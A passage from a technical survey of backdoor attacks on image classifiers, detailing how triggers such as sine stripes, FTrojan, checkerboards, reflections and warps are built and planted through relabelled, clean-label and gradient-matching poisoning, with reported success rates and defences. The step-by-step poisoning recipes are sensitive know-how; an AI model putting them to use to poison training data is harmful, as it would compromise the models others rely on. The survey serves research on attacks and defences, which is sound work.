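The team also planted two backdoors in one network, using the ramp for the digit 5 and a triangle, which rises to the middle of the image and then falls, for the digit 9. Both worked with fairly high probability, but the network sometimes confused the two targets when the ramp was present, perhaps because the left half of the triangle is identical to a ramp.

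### Results on traffic signs

In the traffic-sign test, Barni and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, on 16 classes with about 1,000 images each, resized to 32 × 32 pixels. They added the sine from the worked example (Δ = 20, *f* = 6) to 20% of the target class, or about 200 images. They describe this wave as almost invisible. The success rates below are for four increasing strengths of the sine at test time.

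| Target sign | Weakest | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (class 1) | 73% | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| Speed limit (class 3) | 39% | 62% | 76% | 87% |
| Prohibition (class 7) | 52% | 71% | 83% | 93% |
| Danger (class 13) | 26% | 48% | 60% | 78% |

These rates overstate the attack's overall success because each is an average over only seven of the 15 possible source classes, those on which the attack worked best. If the attack had failed completely on the other eight, the 93% would fall to 43% over all 15, so the usual attack success rate lies between 43% and 93%.

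The network learned the signal, but the attacker often had to make it much stronger at test time to change the classification. Altering more than 20% of the class brought little improvement, unlike with the digits. Accuracy on clean signs stayed above 95% in every class. When a speed-limit sign was the target, other speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to attack, which suggests that the stripes worked best on images that already resembled the target.

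Two sine waves of different frequencies can also act as triggers for two target classes. With *f* = 6 for class 1 and *f* = 3 for class 7, success rates were 80% and 56% at a test strength of 40, and 90% and 67% at 60, again averaged over the seven best classes.

### The sine wave on CIFAR-10

Barni and colleagues did not test their trigger on CIFAR, so the many CIFAR results come from other teams. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) reports 98.08% attack success on a ResNet-18, with 94.69% clean accuracy. It used *f* = 6 but doubled the amplitude to 40, and it altered 2,500 images, half the target class. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.5% attack success with 500 altered images.

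The attack fails under tighter limits. When Yang and Huang's team allowed only 20 poisoned images and a maximum change of 10 steps per pixel value, the sine trigger's success rate was 0.36%, which is no sign of a backdoor. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports intermediate results in active learning, where the model helps choose its own training images. With 1% poisoning, more than half the target classes had success rates above 50%, and some exceeded 70%.

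### FTrojan

If a sine wave is two coefficients in the frequency domain, an attacker can also start there and choose the coefficients directly. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, did this with an attack called FTrojan, which builds the trigger in five steps:

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (U and V).
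2. Cut U and V into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform, which works like the Fourier transform but uses only cosines.
3. Add a fixed amount to two coefficients in each block, (15, 15) and (31, 31). The amount is 30 for small images and 50 for large ones.
4. Reverse the cosine transform.
5. Convert the image back to red, green and blue.

The attack leaves Y, the brightness channel, unchanged because human eyes are more sensitive to brightness than to colour. Each index counts half-waves across the block, so (15, 15) is a medium frequency and (31, 31) is the highest. In pixels, the high-frequency part is a one-pixel checkerboard that is strongest in the middle of the block and fades towards the edges. Every step before clipping is linear, so the result is one fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any image.

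When relabelled images made up 5% of the training data, FTrojan succeeded on 99.97% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, 99.25% on traffic signs and 99.38% on 16 ImageNet classes. The rates were 99.94% on MNIST and 99.83% on a set of celebrity faces. The average of these five rates is 99.7%, although the average given in the paper's introduction is 98.78%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 87.12% to 86.05%, and poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for a high success rate.

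Wang and colleagues compared the sine, a 4 × 4 white patch and FTrojan on CIFAR-10 and found success rates of 95.76%, 94.80% and 99.97%. The larger difference was in how much each trigger altered the image. They measured this by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where *r* is the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

The sine trigger had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.2 decibels, which implies a typical change of 14 steps in pixel intensity and matches a wave with Δ = 20. FTrojan's ratio was 40.9 decibels, which implies a change of about 2.3 steps. FTrojan worked slightly better while changing pixels about a sixth as much.

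The choice of frequency explains part of this. When Wang and colleagues placed the trigger at a single low frequency, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 84.2% at (2, 6), 70.9% at (4, 4) and only 13.7% at (8, 8). From (12, 16) upwards it was above 99%. The pattern was broadly similar on traffic signs, with success rates of 45% to 81% at the three low frequencies and 92% to 99% at the others. The network had six convolutional layers and was only 87% accurate without poisoning, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current classifiers.

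To make FTrojan also work with correct labels, Wang and colleagues raised the added amount from 30 to 50 and distorted each poison image with an adversarial perturbation before adding the trigger. The perturbation makes the image's real content harder to learn from. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was then 97.69% with both frequencies, 94.89% with the high frequency alone and 53.33% with the medium frequency alone.

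### The 3S attack

A few unusually large frequency coefficients are easy to miss in the image but can stand out in a frequency plot. Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *3S-Attack* by taking the trigger from a real image of the target class.

The attacker first trains a preliminary classifier and uses Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the regions that influenced a classification. The attacker then multiplies the chosen image by its heat map, which keeps those regions and darkens the rest. Next, the attacker applies the cosine transform to the original and darkened images and keeps the coefficients that differ little between them, typically 1% to 5% of the total. Yin and colleagues take these to be the frequencies that matter for classification.

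To poison another image, the attacker moves its coefficients at those frequencies part of the way towards the stored values, reverses the transform, caps the change to each pixel and changes the label to the target class. This amounts to applying a semi-transparent patch in the frequency domain, with the selected coefficients as the mask and the stored values as the pattern. Unlike a sine wave or FTrojan, it changes each image by a different amount.

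| Dataset | Attack success rate | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.47% | 46.01 |
| German traffic signs | 94.12% | 32.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.29% | 35.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.38% | 31.68 |
| Animal-10 (128 × 128 photographs) | 97.42% | 30.83 |

On CIFAR-10, both numbers are worse than those Wang and colleagues reported for FTrojan in 2021, though the networks differ and Yin and colleagues did not compare the two attacks directly. Their attack's advantage is concealment, as a detector trained on frequency plots flagged 1.46% of the triggered traffic signs, compared with 100% for a patch. The pixel cap can weaken the trigger. On CIFAR-10, selecting too many frequencies lowered the success rate, probably because the cap then undid much of the change.

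*FreqDoor* (2026) applies the idea of borrowing frequencies from another image to models that process images and text together. Within selected frequency bands, the attack mixes in the wave strengths of a chosen source image. It keeps the positions of the original waves, which preserves the visible content.

### The Checkerboard trigger

All these designs involve choosing frequencies by hand or from a trained model. In May 2026, Yang and Huang's team derived a pattern from a general property of photographs, without any images or training. They look for a pattern δ, with every entry between −1 and 1, that shifts an image as far as possible relative to how much photographs naturally vary:

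$$\max_{\delta}\ \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

The matrix Σ records how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. Its inverse gives a high score to patterns that photographs rarely contain. This matches Flynn and colleagues' finding that triggers work best along directions in which the data vary least.

An attacker without data cannot calculate Σ. Yang and Huang's team therefore assume that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and they use the same pattern *g* in all three colour channels. The score to maximise becomes

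$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } p,q} (g_p - g_q)^2 + \beta \sum_{p} g_p^2$$

where λ and β are positive constants and each pixel's neighbours are those above, below, left and right. A squared difference can be at most 4, when one pixel is +1 and its neighbour is −1, and a squared entry can be at most 1. A checkerboard that alternates at every pixel reaches all these limits at once. Only that pattern and its negative do, whatever the values of λ and β. The attacker multiplies it by the chosen amplitude, adds it to some target-class images and leaves their labels alone.

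The checkerboard has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient per channel, at the highest frequency in both directions. On CIFAR images, a checkerboard of amplitude 10 has an L2 norm of about 554, compared with 392 for a sine with the same maximum change, because a sine reaches its maximum only at the peaks.

The proof shows that the checkerboard is best for this score, which is not the same as being easiest for a network to learn. Yang and Huang's team tested that separately by planting different patterns in 20 CIFAR-10 images, with a maximum change of 10 steps:

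| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random values between −1 and 1 | 0.64% |
| Random choice of −1 or 1 at each pixel | 4.15% |
| Pattern computed from CIFAR-10, colours free to differ | 10.23% |
| Checkerboard with 2 × 2 pixel squares | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes, alternating every row | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, alternating every column | 84.01% |
| Pattern computed from CIFAR-10, same in all colours | 93.48% |
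| One-pixel checkerboard | 95.72% |

The random pattern of −1s and 1s changes every value by as much as the checkerboard does, so the total size of the change cannot explain the difference in their success. Doubling the width of the checkerboard's squares halves its frequency and cuts success to about a third. The two sets of stripes have the same theoretical score, so the theory does not explain the 26-point difference in their success.

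The next table gives the main results, all for a ResNet-18 and averaged over five runs. CelebA-8 is a set of face photographs in eight classes.

| Dataset | Poison images | Share of target class | Amplitude | Zero-poison rate | Success | Success at 1.5 times the amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 10 | 5.20% | 95.72% | 99.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 10 | 0.07% | 96.39% | 99.48% |
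| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 10 | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet-100 | 520 | 40% | 16 | 0.01% | 83.76% | 98.14% |

The poisoning budget on CIFAR-10 is far below the 20% of a class that Barni and colleagues needed. Even a single poisoned image gave a 74.41% success rate. Success averaged 93.04% over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the result does not depend on choosing an easy target class. The attack is much harder on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100 it needed a higher amplitude and 40% of the target class, and reducing the number of poisoned images from 520 to 460 cut success to 59.23%.

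Strengthening the trigger only at test time raised the attack's success rate here, as it did in 2019. With 20 CIFAR-10 images and a training amplitude of 4, the success rate was 37.47% when the test amplitude was also 4 and 95.92% when it was 10.

The checkerboard's high frequency makes it easy to learn but also easy to erase. On CIFAR-10, a moderate Gaussian blur reduced the attack's success rate to 0.67% and left clean accuracy at 93.08%. JPEG compression at quality 85 reduced the success rate to 0.64% on CIFAR-10 and 0.16% on ImageNet-100. At quality 95, the attack still worked on 44.77% of CIFAR-10 images. Compression is a practical obstacle for an attacker who posts images online, because many websites recompress uploads.

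A defender who knows the pattern can instead measure how much checkerboard an image contains and subtract it. This lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 only to 50.04%, and doubling the trigger's amplitude at test time brought it back to 89.19%. The subtraction is exact when no pixel has hit 0 or 255, so the remaining attack success probably comes from images with very dark or bright areas, where clipping has distorted the pattern.

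The attacker can get around blurring by using 2 × 2 squares, but this requires more poison images. With 100 poison images instead of 20, the coarser pattern succeeded on 70.84% of CIFAR-10 images after the same blur, and on 99.84% when the attacker also doubled the amplitude at test time. After JPEG compression at quality 85, it succeeded on 47.54% of images at the training amplitude and 98.44% at double that amplitude.

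## Other trigger families and how visible they are

Patches overwrite pixels and stripes add to them. Other triggers change an image's colours, bend its outlines or use a different pattern for every image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, describe most of these designs with a generalised version of the patch formula:

$$T(x) = \phi^{-1}\big((1-M)\odot\phi(x) + M\odot P\big)$$

The function φ converts the image into another form, the mask *M* and pattern *P* act on that form, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back to pixels. For a patch, φ leaves the image unchanged, while for the 3S attack it is the cosine transform.

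### Blended images and reflections

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a second image *k* into the whole picture:

$$T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

Chen and colleagues blended a second image *k*, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into the original image *x*. This changes each pixel value by α(*k* − *x*), so at α = 0.2 no value changes by more than 51 on the 0–255 scale. The attacker knew neither the network nor its training data, which was about 600,000 face photographs of 1,283 people. With 115 poison images, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues recommend a small α in training, to hide the pattern, and a larger one at test time. In a variant, they blended only a pair of sunglasses into the poison images, at α = 0.2, and used opaque sunglasses at test time. This variant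 needed 57 poison images to exceed a 90% success rate.

A reflection trigger imitates a photograph taken through glass. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, add a second photograph *r* after convolving it with a small kernel *h*:

$$T(x) = x + r * h$$

If the reflection is in focus, *h* is a number between 0.05 and 0.4 that dims it. If it is out of focus, *h* is a Gaussian blur. For thick glass, which produces a double reflection, *h* is two pulses a few pixels apart.

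The reflection attack is clean-label. Liu and Ma's team started with 5,000 everyday photographs, trained trial networks on poisoned data and kept the 200 reflections that most often moved images to the target class. They added reflections to 20% of the target class's training images. On 12 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-34 assigned 82.11% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 63.84% when the trigger was a sine wave. The test reflections came from the same 200 photographs, so other reflections may work less well. Reflections can also confuse clean networks, so some of the 82.11% may not be due to the poisoning. In one of the team's examples, a network labelled a black bear behind glass as a rocking chair with 82% confidence.

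### Colour filters and rounding

A colour filter recalculates every pixel's colour by the same rule. In the simplest case, the new colour at position *p* is

$$T(x)_p = A x_p + b$$

where the 3 × 3 matrix *A* mixes red, green and blue, and *b* shifts the result. Instagram filters such as Nashville and Kelvin, which several teams have used as triggers, can follow more complicated rules. An attacker can plant a filter with relabelled images alone, although one version, DFST, requires control of training.

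BppAttack instead rounds each colour value to a coarser scale. If the scale has steps of size *q*, no value moves by more than *q*/2.

### Warping

A warping trigger moves the image's content without adding anything to it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, fill each position *p* with the colour found a short distance away in the original:

$$T(x)(p) = x\big(p + W(p)\big)$$

The field *W*, which gives the direction and distance for every position, is the same for all images. The attacker builds it once:

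1. Lay a 4 × 4 grid of points over the image and draw a random horizontal and vertical shift for each point.
2. Divide the shifts by their average size and multiply them by a strength *s*, here 0.5.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the points to get a shift for every pixel.
4. Shorten any shift that would reach outside the image.

A shifted position usually falls between pixels, so the program averages the neighbouring colours. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained in the ordinary way learned small pixel-level side effects instead of the warp. They therefore added training images with randomly disturbed warps and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the attack then succeeded on 99.55% of images with the right warp, while accuracy on images with disturbed warps was 93.55%, close to the clean accuracy of 94.15%. When they used a phone to photograph 50 warped images on a screen, the attack worked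 on 96%.

Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who controls training. An attacker who controls only the data could in principle insert both kinds of warped image, but at Nguyen and Tran's settings those images would make up 30% of the training set.

### Triggers computed for each image

In an input-aware attack, a second neural network *g* draws a new pattern for each image:

$$T(x) = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot g(x)$$

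Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train *g* and the classifier together. About 10% of the training images carry their own pattern and the target label. Another 10% carry a pattern made for a different image and keep their correct label, which teaches the classifier to ignore borrowed patterns. A further term in the training loss penalises similar patterns for different images *x* and *x*′:

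$$\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert}{\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert}$$

Without this term, *g* ends up producing the same pattern for every image. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.32% of images when each carried the pattern generated for it. When images carried patterns generated for other images, the classifier correctly labeled 88.16% of them, compared with 94.65% of clean images, so the patterns were mostly but not entirely specific to their images. The attacker needs control of training because *g* and the classifier are trained together.

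The table sorts the designs by where they act, whether they vary between images and what kind of change they make.

| Trigger | Area | Across images | Kind of change | Attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Local | Fixed pattern | Replaces values | Poisoned data |
| Sine stripes | Global | Fixed pattern | Additive | Poisoned data |
| Blended image | Global | Fixed pattern | Additive, as a weighted average | Poisoned data |
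| Reflection | Global | Drawn from a pool | Additive | Poisoned data |
| Colour filter | Global | Fixed rule | Recolours | Poisoned data (DFST: control of training) |
| Rounding | Global | Fixed rule | Rounds values | Control of training |
| Warping | Global | Fixed field | Geometric | Control of training |
| Input-aware | Local | Computed from each image | Replaces values | Control of training |

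A fixed rule can still change each photograph differently. For example, a warp has no effect on a plain white wall but visibly bends the edge of a round sign.

### Measuring visibility

Pixel distances such as the L2 norm add up the changes without regard to where they fall. Structural similarity (SSIM) instead compares small windows of the original *x* and the triggered image *z*:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_z + c_1)(2\sigma_{xz} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_z^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_z^2+c_2)}$$

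Here μ is the average value in a window, σ² the variance and σ with two subscripts the covariance, while *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Slightly brightening a whole window lowers the score only a little, but adding noise to a smooth sky lowers it a lot, which is closer to how people see. In Liu and Ma's tests on traffic signs, blurred reflections scored 0.896 and double reflections 0.786, though their attack success rates were almost the same (90.46% and 90.33%).

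The most direct way to measure visibility is to ask people. For each of five triggers, Nguyen and Tran (2021) mixed 25 clean images of traffic signs with 25 triggered ones. They explained the trigger to 40 people, who then judged whether each image was genuine. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, which would be 50% from guessing.

| Trigger | Wrong on triggered images | Wrong on clean images |
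|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Blended image | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Sine stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Warping | 38.6% | 17.4% |

Warping was by far the hardest trigger to spot, but people still recognised 61% of the warped signs. They recognised 97% of the striped ones, even though Barni and colleagues had described their sine wave as almost invisible on traffic signs. Stronger stripes may partly explain that difference from their description. The participants also knew what to look for, unlike someone skimming a large dataset.

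Pixel distance ranks stripes and reflections differently than human detection does. Liu and Ma's team measured a mean squared change of 75 for reflections and 202 for stripes, and concluded that reflections were stealthier. Nguyen and Tran's participants detected both almost every time.

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this mismatch on a larger scale. They ran 10 backdoor attacks and 10 adversarial example attacks on six datasets, and compared 24 numerical measures with more than 30,000 human judgements. Most of the attacks made visible changes. Some measures were useful guides, but a considerable gap remained between measured image quality and what people noticed.

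### Why an invisible trigger leaves traces in the network

A trigger that barely changes the pixels must still change the label. In most classifiers, the last layer gives each class *c* a score *w*ᶜ · *r* + *b*ᶜ, where *r* is the image's representation, and the highest score wins. Suppose the true class *y* leads the target class *t* by a margin γ on the clean image. To overturn that lead, the trigger must move the representation by at least

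$$\lVert r(T(x)) - r(x) \rVert \geq \frac{\gamma}{\lVert w_y - w_t \rVert}$$

This limit doesn't depend on the size of the pixel change. It also doesn't guarantee that a defender can find the poison images, because their representations could lie among those of clean target-class images.

Wang and Mei's team split a backdoored network's activations into a part that responds to the trigger and a part that responds to the image's content. When the first part is close to a particular value, the network outputs the target class whatever the second part contains.

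The weights can reveal a backdoor even without the trigger. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) rescaled each neuron's weights and bias within a small limit to cause as many errors as possible on clean CIFAR-10 images. Networks with a patch or input-aware backdoor made more errors than a clean network under the same limit, and they misclassified most of those images as the target class. Removing the most sensitive neurons cut the input-aware attack's success rate from 98.49% to 0.88%, which is strong evidence that those neurons carried the backdoor.

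### The Quiet Triggers study

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues measured the traces backdoors leave in images, representations and weights together. They ran ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, mostly at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%. Their main comparison covers 76 backdoored ResNet-18 networks. The attacks include patches, blended images, warping, rounding and DFST's style filter, but not sine stripes, reflections or input-aware triggers.

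The next table shows CIFAR-100 results with 5% poison, where all five triggers worked almost perfectly. Pixel changes are on the 0 to 255 scale. The silhouette score measures how far apart the representations of poison and clean images lie, from about 0 when they overlap to 1 when they are fully separate. Activation change is the trigger's largest effect on any channel in the last convolutional layer. The combined score divides each channel's change by the change in a clean network, multiplies the result by an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers, and averages over channels.

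| Trigger | Success | Largest pixel change | L2 norm | Silhouette | Activation change | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 214 | 742 | 0.511 | 7.3 | 27.7 |
| Blended image | 99.7% | 49 | 1,270 | 0.435 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Style filter | 100% | 126 | 2,880 | 0.509 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| Warping | 99.8% | 45 | 418 | 0.492 | 20.9 | 25.4 |
| Rounding | 99.9% | 5 | 133 | 0.527 | 16.3 | 52.4 |

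Rounding changed the image least by both pixel measures, yet it had the highest silhouette and combined scores. The style filter changed the image most and had the lowest combined score. The silhouette scores are too close together to rank the triggers reliably. The combined score typically varied by about 7% across repeated training runs on CIFAR-10, so the larger differences between triggers on that score are unlikely to be due to chance.

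Rounding also needed more poison. On Tiny ImageNet with 0.3% poison, it succeeded on only 4.72% of images, compared with 87.94% for warping and 94.04% for a patch.

Some attacks leave little trace inside the network. Adap-Patch, which weakens the link between trigger and label during training, had silhouette scores of 0.02 to 0.20 in 15 CIFAR-10 runs, while the lowest score among 28 networks with ordinary triggers was 0.37. The attack succeeded at least 80% of the time in 13 of those 15 runs, but its trigger was much stronger at test time, with an L2 norm of about 1,730 compared with 530 in the poison images. Grond, which suppresses unusually sensitive channels during training, left the smallest traces in the weights, but no attack left the smallest traces in all three places.

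Across the 76 networks, measures of image change agreed well with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.66. Their correlation was −0.11 with traces in representations and −0.24 with traces in the weights. The second correlation suggests that less visible triggers leave larger traces in the weights, but its 95% confidence interval (−0.41 to 0.07) includes zero. The evidence that image measures fail to predict internal traces is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this trade-off.

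## How triggers enter the training data

A training example is an image with a label. An attacker who controls both has the easiest task, but many attackers control only one. For example, someone who posts photographs online doesn't choose the labels a company later gives them, and a hired annotator who chooses labels can't alter the photographs.

### Changing the image and the label

In relabelled poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and labels them as the target class. It needs few images because training changes the network most where the network is wrong. Write *p* for the probability that the network gives to an image's training label. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the push on that label's score is

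$$1 - p$$

Suppose a striped truck is labelled "deer". A network that can already tell trucks from deer might give that label a probability of *p* = 0.01, so the push toward it is 0.99. For a striped deer with the same label, *p* might be 0.99 and the push only 0.01. Since only the stripes can explain the wrong labels, the large push mostly strengthens the link between stripes and "deer".

When Turner and colleagues repeated the patch attack of Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, about 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the training set) were enough to plant the backdoor.

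The wrong labels can also reveal the attack. Turner's team trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, including 100 poison images, by how badly their labels fitted. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poison images, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A person checking the worst-fitting 300 would find images labelled as birds that plainly show something else. Deleting only the 20 poison images found this way would leave about 80, which is still enough for a backdoor, so this check is better at revealing the attack than at stopping it.

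### Making correctly labelled images hard to classify

An attacker can avoid wrong labels by putting the patch only on images of the target class, but this mostly failed when Turner and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. Even when they patched a quarter of the class (1,250 images), the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. The network can classify these images without the patch, so training does almost nothing to make it rely on the patch.

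Their solution was to keep the label correct and make *p* small by altering the image. They did this in two ways before adding the patch. In the first, a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers into an image, blended each target-class image about a fifth of the way towards an image of another class. In the second, they applied an adversarial perturbation that made a separately trained network as wrong as possible about the true label *y*:

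$$x' = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert_2 \le 300} \mathcal{L}(x', y)$$

Here 𝓛 is the training loss. A change with a norm of 300 typically shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by about 5 on the 0–255 scale, and every image the team inspected still looked like its label.

With the perturbation and only 75 poison images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for half the target classes. Larger perturbations worked better but made the labels less plausible. Clean accuracy did not change noticeably unless the attacker poisoned the whole target class. In that case, the network relied entirely on the patch and misclassified every clean image of the class.

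The training loss is good evidence that the network learned to classify the poisoned images by the patch and not by the car. In a run with 300 poisoned car images, the loss on those images was at least as low as on clean ones. With the patch removed, the loss on the same images stayed high throughout training.

However, making the poison images hard to classify is not enough. Adding a little random noise to them strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a heavily blurred or noisy image has no strong features besides the patch, so the network learns only a weak link between patch and label. In an ordinary test image, the clear features outweigh that link. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the patch has to outweigh competing features during training too. This would also explain why they worked better than the blended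 images, which tended to be blurry.

The patch remained visible in these experiments. To hide it, the team changed the corner pixel values by only 16 instead of replacing the pixels, which raised the number of images needed to at least 300. They could still use the opaque patch at test time, and it succeeded on almost every image wherever the faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time. Random cropping and flipping during training made a patch in one corner almost useless but made copies in all four corners more effective.

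Other teams later measured lower success rates. In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), Souri, Fowl and colleagues limited the whole change, including the patch, to 16 steps per pixel value and measured an average success rate of 3.66% with 500 poison images. In *Checkerboard* (2026), Yang and Huang's team measured 23.12% with the attack's published settings and the same number of images. The strength of the patch at test time may explain part of the gap, since the near-perfect rates in 2019 depended on an opaque patch.

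### Hiding the trigger from the training set

An attacker can also leave the trigger out of the training images altogether. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, did this for a victim who takes a pretrained network, freezes most of it and trains only the last layer. That layer receives the representation *r* of an image and never the pixels. The attacker therefore looks for a poison image *z* that looks like a target-class image *u* but has the representation of a patched source-class image *T*(*s*):

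$$\min_z \lVert r(z) - r(T(s))\rVert^2 \quad\text{with every value of } z \text{ within 16 steps of } u$$

Training the last layer on *z* is almost the same as training it on a patched source image with the wrong label, but a person looking at *z* sees an ordinary picture with the right label.

A single poison image *z* would work only for one source image and one patch position, so Saha and colleagues optimised many poison images. In each round, they drew new source images and put the patch in random places. They then paired each patched image with the poison image whose representation was closest, and adjusted the poison images to bring the representations in each pair closer together.

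Their main test used ten pairs of ImageNet classes, including the slot machine and Australian terrier pair that Hayase and Oh later used. The patch was 30 × 30 pixels on a 224 × 224 image (1.8% of the area), and the attacker added 100 poison images to 800 clean ones of the target class. Accuracy on patched source images fell from 98.7% with a clean network to 43.7% with the poisoned one. With only two classes, every error is a success for the attacker, so the attack success rate was 56.3% and the zero-poison rate was 1.3%. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with an 8 × 8 patch in a corner and 800 poison images, the success rate was 81.8%.

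Saha and colleagues also ran relabelled poisoning in the same ImageNet setting, which shows what hiding the trigger costs.

| Poison images | Hidden trigger | Visible patch, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The disadvantage is small, as expected if the last layer receives nearly the same examples either way. The values in both columns are low for relabelled poisoning, probably because the patch moves around and the frozen layers can't adapt to it.

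The method depends on a fixed representation, so it weakens when the victim retrains more of the network. With poison images built for an earlier layer, success fell from 49.6% to 35.4% when the victim retrained three layers instead of one. When Souri and colleagues trained networks from scratch on such images, the average success rate was 4.09%. The attack is also weaker when it must work on every source class. In a 20-class task with 400 poison images, it succeeded on 69.3% of patched images from one chosen class but only 30.7% of those from all the other classes.

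### Sleeper Agent and gradient matching

Souri and colleagues wanted a hidden trigger that works on networks trained from scratch, where no representation stays fixed. They matched gradients instead. The gradient is the direction in which a set of examples moves the network's weights during training. Write *g*ₐ for the gradient that patched source images with the target label would produce, and *g*ₚ for the gradient of the correctly labelled poison images. The attacker adjusts the poison images to minimise

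$$1 - \frac{g_p \cdot g_a}{\lVert g_p\rVert\,\lVert g_a\rVert}$$

which is zero when the two directions are identical. If they stay close throughout training, the victim's network learns roughly what relabelled poisoning would have taught it. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a substitute network on clean data.
2. Choose the target-class images with the largest gradients.
3. Adjust their pixels in 250 small updates, never moving a value more than 16 steps from the original.
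4. Pause several times along the way to retrain the substitute on the current poison images, so that its gradients resemble those of a victim that has been learning from poison.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 poison images (1% of the training set) assigned 85.27% of source images to the target class when they carried an 8 × 8 patch at test time. Its clean accuracy was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% without poison. With 50 poison images, the attack's success rate was 24.71%. On full ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, the success rate was 44% for a 30 × 30 patch and 50.5% for a 45 × 45 patch.

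Gradient matching alone succeeded only 33.95% of the time on CIFAR-10, with poison images chosen at random and no retraining. Choosing the images by gradient raised this to 63.49%, retraining raised it to 59.42%, and the full attack, which uses both, reached 85.27%. Yet most attacks still choose their poison images at random, as *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* points out.

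These rates are averages over random pairs of classes, and Souri and colleagues report that individual pairs range from nearly complete success to very little. The rates also come from attacks in which the substitute had the same architecture as the victim. When the poison images were made with one ResNet-18, the attack succeeded on only 29.10% of patched images against a MobileNet-V2 and 31.96% against a VGG11. Using several substitutes of other architectures raised these rates to 42.40% and 55.28%. Halving the limit of 16 steps to 8 cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 37.32%.

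### Clean-label attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still describe clean-label poisoning as harder to notice but less effective than relabelled poisoning. Examples are *NT-ML*, on image classifiers, and *HalluProbe* (2026), on models that process images and text. The newest results show that this depends heavily on the trigger.

In May 2026, Yang and Huang's team compared their one-pixel checkerboard with nine other clean-label attacks, including the older attacks above and three newer ones. Narcissus optimises a single pattern against a substitute network. COMBAT trains a network that generates triggers. BAAT uses a generative model to edit a visible attribute of the image, so no limit on pixel changes applies to it.

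| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 poison images | CIFAR-10, 500 poison images | ImageNet-100, 520 poison images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-classify images with a patch | 0.57% | 23.12% | 0.13% |
| Sine stripes | 0.36% | 92.5% | 0.11% |
| Gradient matching | 0.70% | 61.3% | 0.00% |
| Narcissus | 0.53% | 50.1% | 10.25% |
| COMBAT | 6.08% | 92.18% | 57.68% |
| BAAT | 34.99% | 95.12% | 93.40% |
| Checkerboard | 95.72% | 100% | 83.76% |

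Except for BAAT, the first column limits changes to 10 steps and the last column limits them to 16. The middle column uses each attack's published settings. Gradient matching has an easier task than the other attacks because it only has to fool the network on one source class.

With 500 images, several clean-label attacks are about as successful as relabelled ones, but with 20, only the checkerboard works reliably. Turner and colleagues needed 75 relabelled images for a patch, but the two experiments used different triggers, so they don't show that correct labels make a trigger easier to learn. A relabelled checkerboard would probably need fewer than 20 images.

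Yang and Huang's team designed the checkerboard, and the tight limit on pixel changes suits it better than attacks designed for larger changes. However, the team gave every attack that needs a substitute network one with the same architecture as the victim. BAAT led on ImageNet-100, but it changed the images much more noticeably.

### Changing only the labels

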